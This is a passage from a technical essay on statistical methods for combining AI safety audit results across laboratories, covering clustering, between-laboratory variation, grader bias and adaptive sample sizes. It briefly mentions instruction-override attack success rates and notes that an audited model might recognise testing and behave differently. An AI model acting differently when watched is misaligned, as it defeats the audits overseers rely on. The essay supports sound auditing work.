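Independent cases can still provide different amounts of evidence. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the result gives 3.78 bits in favour of a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, which multiplies the odds by about 14. When the rates compared are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result gives only 0.375 bits in favour of the lower rate and multiplies the odds by 1.3. A rule based on counts would give both tests the same weight.

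At these lower rates, a single failure in 520 prompts provides 0.625 bits of evidence for the higher rate, which is more than a clean result provides for the lower rate. The two results provide equal evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate is half that. The higher rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of independent prompts. For laboratory C, it would be 0.028% with 2,500 independent prompts but about 0.15% with an effective number of 455.

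Above the crossing point, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, but the two don't always point in opposite directions. In 520 prompts, a model with a failure rate of 1% would fail about five times, and one with a rate of 0.5% between two and three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either model, so it also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. By Kaur's calculation, one failure switches from favouring the higher rate to favouring the lower one at twice the crossing rate.

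Skilled testing can provide far more evidence per trial than fixed prompts. A red-team campaign, in which testers adapt each attack to the model's last reply, might succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe. Matching that with fixed prompts would take roughly 4,400 clean responses if an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of the prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, five failed runs would together provide only 2.92 bits.

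The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Kaur's success rates are illustrative, so a laboratory would have to measure the real rates on reference models known to be safe or unsafe. Those measurements could be misleading if the audited model recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently.

Lipták's rule that a weight should be proportional to the expected Z score allows for such differences. Suppose a model at the limit fails on 5% of cases at both A and C, but A's prompts are better at exposing the fault, so a model that fails on 6% of C's cases fails on 10% of A's. A's expected excess failure rate is then five times C's, so each of its cases counts as much as 25 of C's. A's 100 cases should get a weight of 10 × 5 = 50, the same as C's 2,500 independent ones. With weights of 50, 20 and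 50, the combined score in the running example is 2.50, well above the threshold. The square root of the effective number of cases is therefore the right weight only if the laboratories' cases are about equally good at distinguishing compliant models from non-compliant ones.

### Disputes over the correction

A laboratory could object that a raw count is a fact, while an effective number depends on debatable choices. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives this objection some support. It compares neighboring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When the analysis treated the questions as independent, the data could not separate four of the nine pairs. The number of unseparated pairs rose to six with the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping questions by difficulty gave nine.

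The choice of test case matters more when clusters are large. Each subject had about 859 questions on average, so even a correlation of 0.002 between results within a subject would give a design effect of 2.7. A correlation that small is hard to estimate from only 14 subjects.

Using the raw count also assumes a value for ρ. It sets ρ to zero, the least plausible value for ten paraphrases of one template. The choice among the remaining plausible values matters only if they lead to different verdicts. The table shows the combined score for C's actual result and for a hypothetical result of 100 failures.

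| ρ within C's templates | C's effective number of cases | Combined score, 125 failures at C | Combined score, 100 failures at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | 1.34 | −0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1,316 | 1.72 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 676 | 2.14 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 455 | 2.38 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 250 | 2.68 | 2.26 |

With 125 failures, the regulator would reject compliance at any correlation ρ above about 0.075, so the parties could disagree widely about ρ without affecting the verdict. With 100 failures, the verdict changes at about 0.47, so choosing 0.4 or 0.5 would decide the audit. A pilot study might not settle which value is right, because when Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to estimate the correlation on the other half, the average error was about 0.1.

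No value of ρ is the cautious choice in every audit. A high value raises the combined score here because it reduces the influence of C, which found the lowest failure rate. If C had found the highest rate, a high value would lower the score and help the developer.

A regulator can avoid choosing ρ by asking each laboratory to report which template every prompt came from. It can then calculate C's standard error from the failure rates of the 250 templates, treating each template as one observation. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend computing intervals for repeated runs by resampling whole problems. The parties can still argue about which prompts belong together, but they can settle much of that by reading the prompts. Counting templates rather than prompts also prevents a laboratory or developer from gaining influence by padding a test set with paraphrases.

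The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, and 250 is far safer than 14. For rare failures, Kaur warns against entering the effective number into an exact binomial test, because the design effect corrects only the variance. A beta-binomial model accounts for the clustering directly by letting the failure rate vary between templates. Both methods require information that developers seldom publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found none that reported how the test results depended on one another.

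## Laboratories that differ by more than chance

Laboratories that use different prompts, languages or graders each have their own failure rate, even if each counts its cases correctly. Running more cases makes the estimate of each rate more precise but does not remove the differences between the rates. The differences that would remain if every laboratory ran infinitely many cases are called between-laboratory variation.

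### Testing whether the laboratories agree

The Z scores are enough to test for this variation. The heterogeneity statistic, Q, is the sum of the squared Z scores minus the square of the combined score under square-root weights:

Q = 2.75² + 2.29² + 0² − 1.34² = 11.0

The squared Z scores measure how far the laboratories lie from the 5% limit. Subtracting the squared combined score removes the distance they have in common and leaves Q, which measures their spread around the pooled failure rate of 5.53%. If all three had the same true rate, close to the limit, Q would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of laboratories. Q would then average 2 and have a probability of about 0.004 of being 11.0 or more, so the three laboratories are probably not measuring the same rate.

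That conclusion holds under two obvious challenges. Calculating the standard errors at the pooled rate instead of the limit lowers Q to 10.0 and raises the p-value to 0.007. If C's prompts were near-copies equivalent to only 455 independent cases, Q would be 7.2 and the p-value 0.027. Clustering inside one laboratory can therefore look like disagreement between laboratories, so the test should use effective numbers of cases.

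A low Q would have been much less informative. With these three sample sizes, a test at the 0.05 level would detect a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in the laboratories' true rates about 20% of the time, and a standard deviation of 2 points about half the time. So a regulator who keeps square-root weights until the test finds disagreement will often keep them when they are wrong.

### What a large laboratory is worth when laboratories vary

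The usual remedy is a random-effects model, which treats each laboratory's true rate as a random draw around an overall average, with standard deviation τ (tau). The null hypothesis is then that this average, over all laboratories of the same kind, is at most 5%.

A laboratory's observed failure rate now varies for two reasons. The choice of cases contributes a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the case-level standard deviation of 0.218, and the laboratory's own way of testing contributes τ². A simple random sample with the same total variance would have an effective number of cases that satisfies

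σ² / effective number = σ²/n + τ²

and solving for the effective number gives

effective number of cases = n / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

As n grows, this approaches σ²/τ² and never exceeds it. For a τ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 119 cases.

| Laboratory | Cases | Effective number at τ = 2 points | Influence share before | Influence share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 54 | 3% | 21% |
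| B | 400 | 92 | 13% | 35% |
| C | 2,500 | 113 | 83% | 44% |

C ran 25 times as many cases as A but now supplies only about twice as much information. Weighting each laboratory by the square root of its effective number gives a combined score of 1.58 and a p-value of 0.057, so the regulator still finds the model compliant, though narrowly. As with clustering, the Z scores have to shrink along with the weights, and A's falls from 2.75 to 2.03 and B's from 2.29 to 1.10. With the old Z scores, the combined score would be 2.62, and the regulator would wrongly declare the model non-compliant.

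Ignoring the variation between laboratories produces many false alarms. If τ is 2 points and the model's average rate across laboratories is exactly 5%, the ordinary score with square-root weights has a variance of 19 instead of 1 and exceeds 1.645 about 35% of the time. Most of that variance comes from C's departure from the average.

The correction greatly reduces power. If the average rate were 6%, the corrected test would reject compliance about 18% of the time, compared with 79% when the laboratories all measured the same rate. Unlimited cases at all three laboratories would raise this only to 22%. To reach 80%, a regulator would need about 25 laboratories with unlimited cases, or 32 with 400 cases each. When laboratories vary this much, adding a new one increases power far more than testing more cases at an existing one.

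### The difficulty of estimating τ

All these figures depend on τ, and the verdict in the running example changes twice as τ increases.

| τ | Ceiling on effective cases | Effective cases at A, B, C | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100, 400, 2,500 | 1.34 | Compliance stands |
| 0.5 points | 1,900 | 95, 330, 1,080 | 1.65 | Non-compliant |
| 1 point | 475 | 83, 217, 399 | 1.80 | Non-compliant |
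| 2 points | 119 | 54, 92, 113 | 1.58 | Compliance stands |
| 3 points | 53 | 35, 47, 52 | 1.29 | Compliance stands |

A small τ shifts weight from C to A and B, which found higher failure rates, so the score rises. When τ is larger, results from three laboratories are also weaker evidence about laboratories in general, so the score falls again. The regulator would reject compliance for any τ between about 0.5 and 1.8 points.

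The most common method of estimating τ, which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, sets the average value of Q equal to its observed value. With these sample sizes, Q averages 2 + 860τ²/σ², where 860 is the total of 3,000 cases minus the sum of the squared case numbers divided by 3,000. The observed Q of 11.0 therefore gives a τ of 2.2 points and a combined score of 1.51. But three laboratories provide only three observations of how laboratories differ, however many cases each one ran, so the 95% confidence interval for τ is wide, from about 0.7 to 19 points. A τ of 19 points is far too large for failure rates near 5%, but even 0.7 points is enough to reverse the verdict.

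The estimate can also be zero when the laboratories do differ. If the true τ were 2 points, these three laboratories would produce a Q below 2, and therefore an estimate of zero, about 22% of the time. Medical researchers often face the same problem. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) reports that classical methods frequently fail to detect variation among two to four studies and so understate the uncertainty of the result. It cites a comprehensive comparison by Bender and colleagues, who concluded that no frequentist method works well in all cases with so few studies.

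One response is to require stronger evidence. Röver (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification for random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, argues that uncertainty about τ calls for an adjustment and that adjusting improves the results. The approach in the title rescales the standard error to match the observed spread and replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution. For three laboratories, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 2.92. The running example scores 1.37, with a p-value of 0.15. This result fairly reflects how little can be learned from three laboratories, but a regulator with only three would seldom be able to act.

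When there are few studies, *Fixed-effects model* (2020) recommends a fixed-effects model, which avoids estimating τ. This model lets the true rates differ but supports conclusions only about the studies at hand. In the running example, the regulator could test whether the plain average of the three laboratories' true rates exceeds 5%. The observed average is 7.8%, which is 2.48 standard errors above the limit when the standard errors are calculated from the observed rates. This gives a p-value of 0.007, so the regulator would reject compliance. The result does not contradict the random-effects result, because it answers a narrower question. The AI model failed too often on average in these three tests, but three tests are too few to predict its average in others. The fixed-effects model therefore suits a rule that limits failures "in testing", while the random-effects model suits one that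 limits them "in use".

Another option is to combine evidence from subgroups within each study instead of whole studies, as *Utilizing subgroup information* proposes. Three laboratories that each reported on five kinds of prompt would supply fifteen results. This would help most where the variation comes from the kinds of prompt. It would help less if one laboratory had a strict grader, because that grader would raise all five of the laboratory's results together and the fifteen would not be independent.

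A plausible range for τ could also come from evidence outside the audit, most obviously from experiments in which several organisations test the same model.

### When institutes tested the same model

Public institutes have run three such exercises. According to UK AISI, their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called NAAIMES. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the pilot that November. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. But the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one.

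The institutes shared their code and output logs and found that the discrepancy came from different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different methods of extracting its final answer. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three error rates fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. If these were the values of τ in the running example, the ceiling on a laboratory's effective number of cases would rise from about 41 to about 625. Three results give only a rough estimate of τ, and part of their spread may be chance, but adding more questions could not have raised this ceiling.

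Prompting made an even larger difference on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions and obtained a score of 73.3, with a margin of error of 0.4. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer improving its prompt and obtained 82.7, with a margin of 0.3. Singapore gave basic instructions with four worked examples and obtained 77.5. The gap of 9.4 points between the British and American scores is more than thirteen times the sum of their margins. The institutes had measured the same model under different instructions, and none of them had made a mistake.

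The second exercise covered two models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese ones to check the effect of the computing environment, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The most useful result for auditors is that an AI judge found fewer unacceptable responses than human annotators did when both graded the same 400 Japanese responses from each model (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). For one model, the judge found 41 and the humans 81; for the other, the counts were 11 and 30.

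Thirty failures in 400 cases is laboratory B's result in the running example and gives a Z score of 2.29. Eleven failures give a Z score of −2.06, low enough to prove compliance even if the developer bore the burden of proof. The choice of grader alone would reverse the verdict on the same responses. The human figures are open to question because the annotators could see which model had produced each response and how the judge had graded it. But every disagreement was over a response that the judge accepted and the humans rejected, so the judge's errors would not have cancelled out over more responses.

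Language can produce large differences without any grading error. In tests by the Japanese institute, attempts to make one model ignore its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. French and English results differed by only about 1% on average, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information and 8 to 10 points better in English on attempts to override their instructions. Two laboratories could therefore agree or disagree depending on their mix of prompts.

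In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British, Australian and European Union institutes agreed on common settings and then varied them one at a time. Seah and colleagues fitted a hierarchical statistical model to the results and found no significant effect from changing the agent's prompt or removing a single tool. A setting that controls the randomness of answers affected one of the two AI models. The choice of benchmark mattered most. These results seem to conflict with the pilot, but the changes here were small departures from a shared starting point, and Seah and colleagues caution that larger ones might matter more. They also found that faults in the test environment had affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed. Such faults could lead a laboratory to underestimate a model's dangerous abilities.

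Grading remained a problem in the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and on as many as 41% in one language. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. A single correction for leniency would therefore make some results less accurate.

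NAAIMES now advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare results. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may show little of what another can do. In audits, differences in grading are errors that the laboratories should remove before anyone combines their results. Using different prompts may reveal failures that a single laboratory would have missed, and τ is a reasonable way to allow for the resulting variation.

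### Why a bias matters more in a large laboratory

Suppose C's grader misses some failures, making C's recorded failure rate one percentage point too low. One point is 2.29 of C's standard errors, so C's Z score falls by 2.29. The combined score falls by 2.09 under square-root weights and 1.32 under equal weights. With correct grading, C would have found 150 failures instead of 125, and the combined score under square-root weights would have been 3.43 instead of 1.34.

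The same bias at A would lower the combined score by only 0.08 under square-root weights. In general, a bias of b at a laboratory with n cases moves that score by

bn / (σ × √total number of cases)

so it has 25 times as much effect at C as at A. C's small standard error multiplies the bias once, when the regulator calculates the Z score, and C's large weight multiplies it again. Equal weights remove the second multiplication but leave the first. The random-effects weights for a τ of 2 points weaken both, and the one-point bias at C then lowers the score by 0.32. This holds whether the bias is an accident or the developer's doing.

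The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for the error that arises when a sample is not random. In Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the starting point is a finite population of N items, of which a dataset records n. The error in the dataset's average is the covariance between an item's value and whether the dataset includes it, divided by the fraction included, n/N. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

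error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between an item's value and its inclusion in the sample, not the intraclass correlation used for near-copies of prompts. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any method of choosing the sample.

Even a tiny correlation between failing and being selected can bias a laboratory's result. If C drew its 2,500 cases from a log of 10 million conversations, a correlation of −0.0007 would lower its failure rate by one percentage point. Random sampling keeps the correlation down to about 1/√N in size, or 0.0003 here, but it can be larger when users volunteer their conversations or a developer supplies them. Meng's example was a survey of voting intentions before the 2016 US presidential election, in which people's willingness to report a vote for Donald Trump had a correlation of only about −0.005 with intending one. With that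 correlation, 2.3 million answers would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng concludes that small, high-quality sources deserve far more weight than their size suggests.

The identity covers errors of selection and assumes that the recorded answers are correct, so a lenient grader is a separate problem. If the grader's bias is a constant b, it adds b² to the mean squared error, just as between-laboratory variation adds τ². With a bias of one percentage point, C's 2,500 cases give an estimate about as accurate as 400 unbiased cases would, and even an unlimited number of cases would only match 475 unbiased ones.

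Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination provide an unusually clear demonstration, because official records later showed the right answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These were the overestimates by mid-May 2021:

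| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The largest survey, run through Facebook, was the least accurate. In April, a random sample of fewer than ten people would have given an estimate at least as accurate. The survey did not adjust for education, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The smallest survey recruited people by post, gave internet access to those without it, and adjusted its results for education, race and other characteristics. Its 95% confidence intervals included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

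Averaging the three surveys in proportion to their size, which corresponds to square-root weights on Z scores, would have produced an estimate 16.3 points too high. Equal weighting would have reduced the error to 11.7 points, still far worse than the smallest survey alone. Random-effects weights lie between these two and could not have done better than equal weighting. They rely on the laboratories' errors being centred on zero, with some results too high and others too low, but all three surveys were too high.

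In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses also missed the official vaccination rate, by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 missed it by 14%, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed from the official rate by more than chance could explain, and 24 of those 29 were too high. Laboratories that all use a lenient AI judge could likewise agree closely on the wrong failure rate. The heterogeneity test would miss this error because it detects only errors that the laboratories do not share.

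### Whether small laboratories get too much say

Critics reasonably object that random-effects weights can give small laboratories too much influence. At a τ of 2 points, each of A's cases counts about twelve times as much as each of C's, and A's influence share rises from 3% to 21%. If A is small because it is inexperienced or short of money, the regulator has increased the influence of the laboratory most likely to be wrong. Röver notes that small medical studies have varied more than large ones.

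This is a good argument against using one τ for every laboratory. Suppose a laboratory like A typically departs from the average by 4 points, one like B by 2 and one like C by 1. Their effective numbers of cases become 23, 92 and 399, A's influence share falls to 4%, and the combined score is 0.74. If instead C, the large laboratory, typically departs by 4 points and A by 1, the score is 2.33 and the regulator rejects compliance. Both calculations use the same 166 failures and differ only in which laboratory the regulator treats as more reliable.

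Sample size does not show which laboratory is better. Small studies may be less reliable on average, but the best of the three American vaccine surveys was by far the smallest, because its organisers put their effort into finding representative respondents. An AI laboratory could likewise spend its budget on expert graders and original prompts, or on thousands of cheap variations. Capping each laboratory's influence share would limit the damage from a large, biased laboratory without requiring an estimate of τ, but it would not identify the better laboratory.

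Combining results can also obscure a fault that only some small laboratories can find. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* reports simulations in which the weighted Z method lost power rapidly as the researchers added studies with no effect to those with a real one. If only A's specialists know how to provoke a particular failure, treating their result as a small laboratory's error would hide a failure the regulator needs to know about.

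Direct evidence about each laboratory is a better basis for trust than its size. A regulator could ask every laboratory to grade the same set of responses, which a panel of people had already graded without seeing any other verdicts. The Japanese comparison needed only 400 responses to reveal a difference of 4.75 points between a judge and human annotators. The regulator could then correct a lenient laboratory's failure rate, as Arawjo recommends for AI judges, instead of just reducing the laboratory's weight. Grading shared responses would not show whether a laboratory had chosen good prompts, so to check that, the laboratories would have to exchange some of their prompts and run them under each other's settings. The institutes did much the same when they traced Singapore's missing six points to a token limit and the code that read the answers.

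## Weights fixed before the results and weights that follow them

The combined score follows a standard normal distribution only if nobody chose the weights after seeing the results. Square-root weights can violate this condition even if nobody changes the formula, because whoever sets a laboratory's number of cases also sets its weight. If a regulator orders a second test because the first looked worrying, and picks its size for the same reason, the weights depend on the results.

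### How far a flexible second test can distort the verdict

This example leaves out laboratory A. B tests 400 cases and reports before C starts. The plan also gives C 400 cases, but the person commissioning the tests can change that number after seeing B's result. The model's true failure rate is exactly 5%, so a verdict of non-compliance would be a false alarm. Someone who wanted that verdict would choose the number of cases for C that made it most likely.

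Write z for B's Z score, y for C's, r for the ratio of C's cases to B's, and c for the critical value, the score above which the regulator rejects compliance (here 1.645). Under square-root weights, the regulator rejects if

(z + √r × y) / √(1 + r) > c

so y has to exceed (c√(1 + r) − z) / √r. When z lies between 0 and c, this hurdle is lowest at r = c²/z² − 1, where it equals √(c² − z²). When z is already above c, the best choice is to cancel C's test and reject on B's result alone. When z is zero or negative, the best choice is to give C as many cases as possible, which drowns B's result and leaves an ordinary 5% chance of a false alarm.

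| B's failures in 400 cases | B's Z score | Most damaging number of cases at C | Chance of a false alarm with that number | Chance with the planned 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | As many as possible | 5% | 1% |
| 23 | 0.69 | 1,885 | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| 26 | 1.38 | 171 | 18% | 17% |
| 28 | 1.84 | None | 100% | 31% |

The overall false-alarm rate follows from treating z and y as the coordinates of a point. The lowest hurdle, y > √(c² − z²), means that the point lies outside a circle of radius c. Two independent standard normal scores fall outside that circle with probability exp(−c²/2), and a quarter of such points have both scores positive. The regulator also rejects when B's score is above c and C's would have been negative, which has probability α/2, where α is the intended false-alarm rate. The opposite case, with B's score negative and C's above c, adds another α/2. The total is

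worst-case false-alarm rate = α + exp(−c²/2) / 4

At the 0.05 threshold this is 0.05 + 0.065, or about 11.5%. Proschan and Hunsberger worked out this worst case for clinical trials in 1995. In *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* (2014), Graf, Bauer and colleagues report the 1995 results as 11.46% for an intended rate of 5%, 6.16% for 2.5% and 2.67% for 1%.

The standard Bonferroni correction, which halves the threshold to allow for two looks at the data, would still leave a false-positive rate above 5%. *Adaptive designs in the time to event setting* (Koh, 2016) explains that someone who knows the first result can skip the analyses that are unlikely to succeed and choose the sizes that are most likely to, which in effect means considering many more than two analyses. The regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 0.02 to hold the worst case at 5%.

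The worst case requires complete freedom over C's size, which Graf and colleagues say trials will hardly ever allow. The maximum would be 7.6% if C had to run between 100 and 1,600 cases, and 6.3% if the regulator could only raise C's number from 400 to at most 1,600. The maximum rises if the laboratories compare the audited model with a reference model and can also change how they divide the cases between the two. For the corresponding clinical trial, Graf and colleagues give a maximum of 18.7%, although reaching it requires knowing the average outcome that the two groups share.

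Each further test adds another chance to reject a true null hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* points out that an analyst who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, with no limit on when to stop, is certain to do so eventually. When the developer bears the burden of proof, a false rejection clears a non-compliant model, so it is the developer who gains from steering the sample sizes.

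### Keeping the planned weights

Cui, Hung and Wang proposed a remedy for clinical trials in 1999, and Koh sets it out in formulas. The analyst fixes the weights from the planned numbers of cases and keeps them however many cases the laboratories actually run. In the example, B and C both keep a weight of √400 = 20, even if C runs 1,600 cases.

This works because a Z score already allows for sample size. When the true rate is 5%, C's score has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever B found and however many cases C runs as a result. *Sequential tests and estimates after overrunning based on p-value combination* (Hall and Ding, 2008) proves the general point that if C's p-value has the right distribution after every possible result at B, it also has the right distribution overall and is independent of B's. The combined score therefore keeps its standard normal distribution when the weights are constant.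 If the weights follow the final sizes, C's score still has mean 0 and variance 1, but the person choosing the sizes can give B's score, z, a large weight when it is high and a small one when it is low.

The guarantee covers a size that depends on B's result, but not a laboratory that watches its own failures accumulate and stops when the count suits it. Stopping that way would mean its Z score no longer had the right distribution.

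PANDA's *Sample Size Re-estimation (SSR)*, a guide for trial statisticians, describes the method as a procedure. The analysts record the combination formula and its weights in advance. At the end, they separate the data used to decide the change in sample size from the data collected afterwards, calculate a test statistic for each part, and combine the two with the recorded weights. An audit would also need a dated record of the plan, to show that the weights were fixed before the results.

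In the running example, suppose the plan had given C 400 cases and someone raised the number to 2,500 after A and B reported. The planned weights would be 10, 20 and 20, and the combined score would be 73.4 / √900 = 2.45. Weights based on the final sizes give 1.34. The regulator would reject the hypothesis of compliance using the planned weights but not using the final ones, so the audit's outcome would depend on whether anyone could show what the plan had been.

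The last column of the table illustrates a second form of the same remedy. After 26 failures at B, the original plan would have had a 17% chance of a false alarm, so the regulator can run a C of any size and test its result alone at the 17% level. After 20 failures, the level would be 1%. These chances average 5% over everything B might find, so a new plan keeps the overall rate if its chance of a false alarm is no higher than the original plan's after the same result at B. For a change of size in a two-stage test, this rule gives the same verdicts as the planned weights. According to *Exact inference for adaptive group sequential designs*, planned weights protect only against changes of sample size, while this rule, due to Müller and Schäfer, also permits changes such as extra looks at the data or a narrower subgroup.

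Hall and Ding identify one exception in which square-root weights based on the final sizes remain valid. If C always runs a fixed multiple of B's cases, say four times as many, the ratio of the weights is constant even when B's number was uncertain. B's p-value must still allow for B's stopping rule. Hall and Ding also recommend weights based on actual sizes when the resulting error is small, which it can be if the second size merely happens to vary with the first result. Their data arrived late from trials that had already stopped, so nobody was choosing the amount to obtain a verdict.

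### The objection that cases count unequally

Using planned weights means giving up the principle that every case should have equal influence. With 400 cases at B and 1,600 at C, one more failure raises B's Z score by 1 / (0.218 × 20) and C's by 1 / (0.218 × 40). Because the weights are equal, each case at B counts twice as much as each case at C.

The loss of information is modest. The efficiency formula gives (20 × 20 + 20 × 40)² / (800 × 2,000), or 90%, so the 2,000 cases are as informative as 1,800. If the true failure rate were 6% and C ran 1,600 cases regardless of B's result, the power would be 62%, compared with 66% for square-root weights and 36% for the original 800 cases. Larger departures from the plan lose more information. If C ran 10,000 cases, the efficiency would be 69%, and it approaches 50% as C's sample grows without limit, because B keeps half the influence.

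The unequal treatment of individual failures is harder to defend in front of a developer or the public:

| B's failures in 400 cases | C's failures in 1,600 cases | Total failures | Score with weights from final sizes | Score with planned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 100 | 119 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| 30 | 82 | 112 | 1.23 | 1.78 |

Under the planned weights, a model with 112 failures in 2,000 cases is non-compliant and one with 119 is not. This violates the principle of sufficiency, which says that if the total contains all the information about the failure rate, how it divides between the laboratories should not matter. Graf and colleagues list the violation of this principle among the criticisms of adaptive designs, along with the complaint that unusual weights mystify non-specialists, and add that these criticisms are disputed.

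One attempt to avoid the problem keeps equal influence for every case and changes the critical value. Koh shows algebraically that this is the same test as the one with planned weights, although some proponents said that it gave no part of the data a reduced weight. The unequal treatment moves from the weights to the critical value. In the table's first row, the critical value for the score in the fourth column would have to rise to 2.18, because B found so few failures, and in the second row it would fall to 1.05. The verdicts are identical to those from the planned weights.

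A better reply is that the ordinary test is safe if the sample size can only go up, and only after a promising first result. *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size does not inflate* (2013) shows that the false-alarm rate then stays at or below its intended level. By a simple definition, a first result is promising if the original plan would have at least a 50% chance of rejecting when the true rate equals the one observed so far. With 400 planned cases at each laboratory, B's Z score would have to be at least 1.645 / √2 = 1.16, which takes 26 failures. A large increase lowers the required score slightly. For example, a score of 0.97, which takes 25 failures, is enough to raise C to 1,600 cases.

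The rule works because more cases at C then make a false alarm less likely. After 26 failures at B, raising C from 400 to 1,600 cases lowers that chance from 17% to about 12.5%. The paper derives the result for normal data and finds that it also holds on average for pass-or-fail data, though not after every possible first result. A regulator who also enlarged C's test after a disappointing result at B would lose this protection, and that is when someone seeking a rejection has the most reason to ask for more cases.

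The critics prefer a group-sequential design, which fixes in advance the possible stopping points and a stricter critical value for each. For instance, the regulator could set 400 cases at each laboratory and reject if the score exceeded 1.875 either after B or after both. Every case then has equal influence, and the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. Koh reports that when two analyses are allowed, even a carefully planned adaptive design needs almost as many cases on average as the best group-sequential one. *Two-stage design with sample size re-estimation* warns that designs can easily be very inefficient if they set the second sample size from the chance of success. For an audit, this favours deciding in advance how large the second test could become. Planned weights are more useful as a remedy when events have forced a change to the plan.

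Changing a sample size for reasons unrelated to the results causes little trouble. In drug trials, statisticians can revise the sample size without knowing which patients received the treatment, and *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes the effect on the false-alarm rate as usually negligible in reasonably large samples. An audit against a fixed limit has no treatment groups to conceal, so anyone who sees its overall failure rate has seen the result. The regulator could still use B's cost per case to set C's sample size without learning how many cases failed.

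### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators accept designs that change during a trial, under certain conditions. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (ICH, 2025), a draft guideline from the international council that harmonises drug rules, says such designs have high potential to speed up development without lowering standards. It defines them as designs with "prospectively planned modifications", according to *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials* (Eglovitch, 2025). In the United States, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025) presents the text as a non-binding draft that is not yet for implementation. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies have welcomed the guideline overall but object to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional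 one.

An older draft paper from EMA, the European medicines regulator, requires the plan not only to control the false-alarm rate but also to include a method for checking that the results before and after the change agree. This second condition suits audits well. With 30 failures at B and 82 at C, the heterogeneity statistic Q is 3.8 (p = 0.05). A regulator who had planned this check would look for a difference in prompts or grading before relying on the score of 1.78.

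The new size can also reveal the earlier result. A laboratory that learns that its quota has jumped from 400 cases to 1,600 can guess that B's findings were borderline, and might grade differently. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* describes the precaution of telling trial sites only that recruitment has not reached its target, without naming the new target.

### Weights estimated from the results

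Even if the sizes are fixed beforehand, the weights can still depend on the results. This happens if an analyst applies Lipták's rule with the observed Z scores instead of the expected ones. Zaykin warns that this substitution invalidates the test.

In the running example, using the observed Z scores of 2.75, 2.29 and 0 as the weights gives a combined score of √(2.75² + 2.29²) = 3.58. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other weights could give a higher score. This shortcut is therefore equivalent to trying every possible set of weights and reporting the set that is worst for the model. If the analyst gave zero weight to any laboratory with a negative score, they would falsely reject a model at the limit about 19% of the time with three laboratories. With two laboratories, the rate is 11.5%. Both this rate and the rejection region are the same as in the worst case for a flexible sample size,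 because choosing the weights that give the highest score after seeing both results again rejects every point outside the circle.

Estimates from an earlier audit or a separate set of reference cases do not cause this problem, because they are fixed before the new results arrive.

### Evidence that allows for changes of plan

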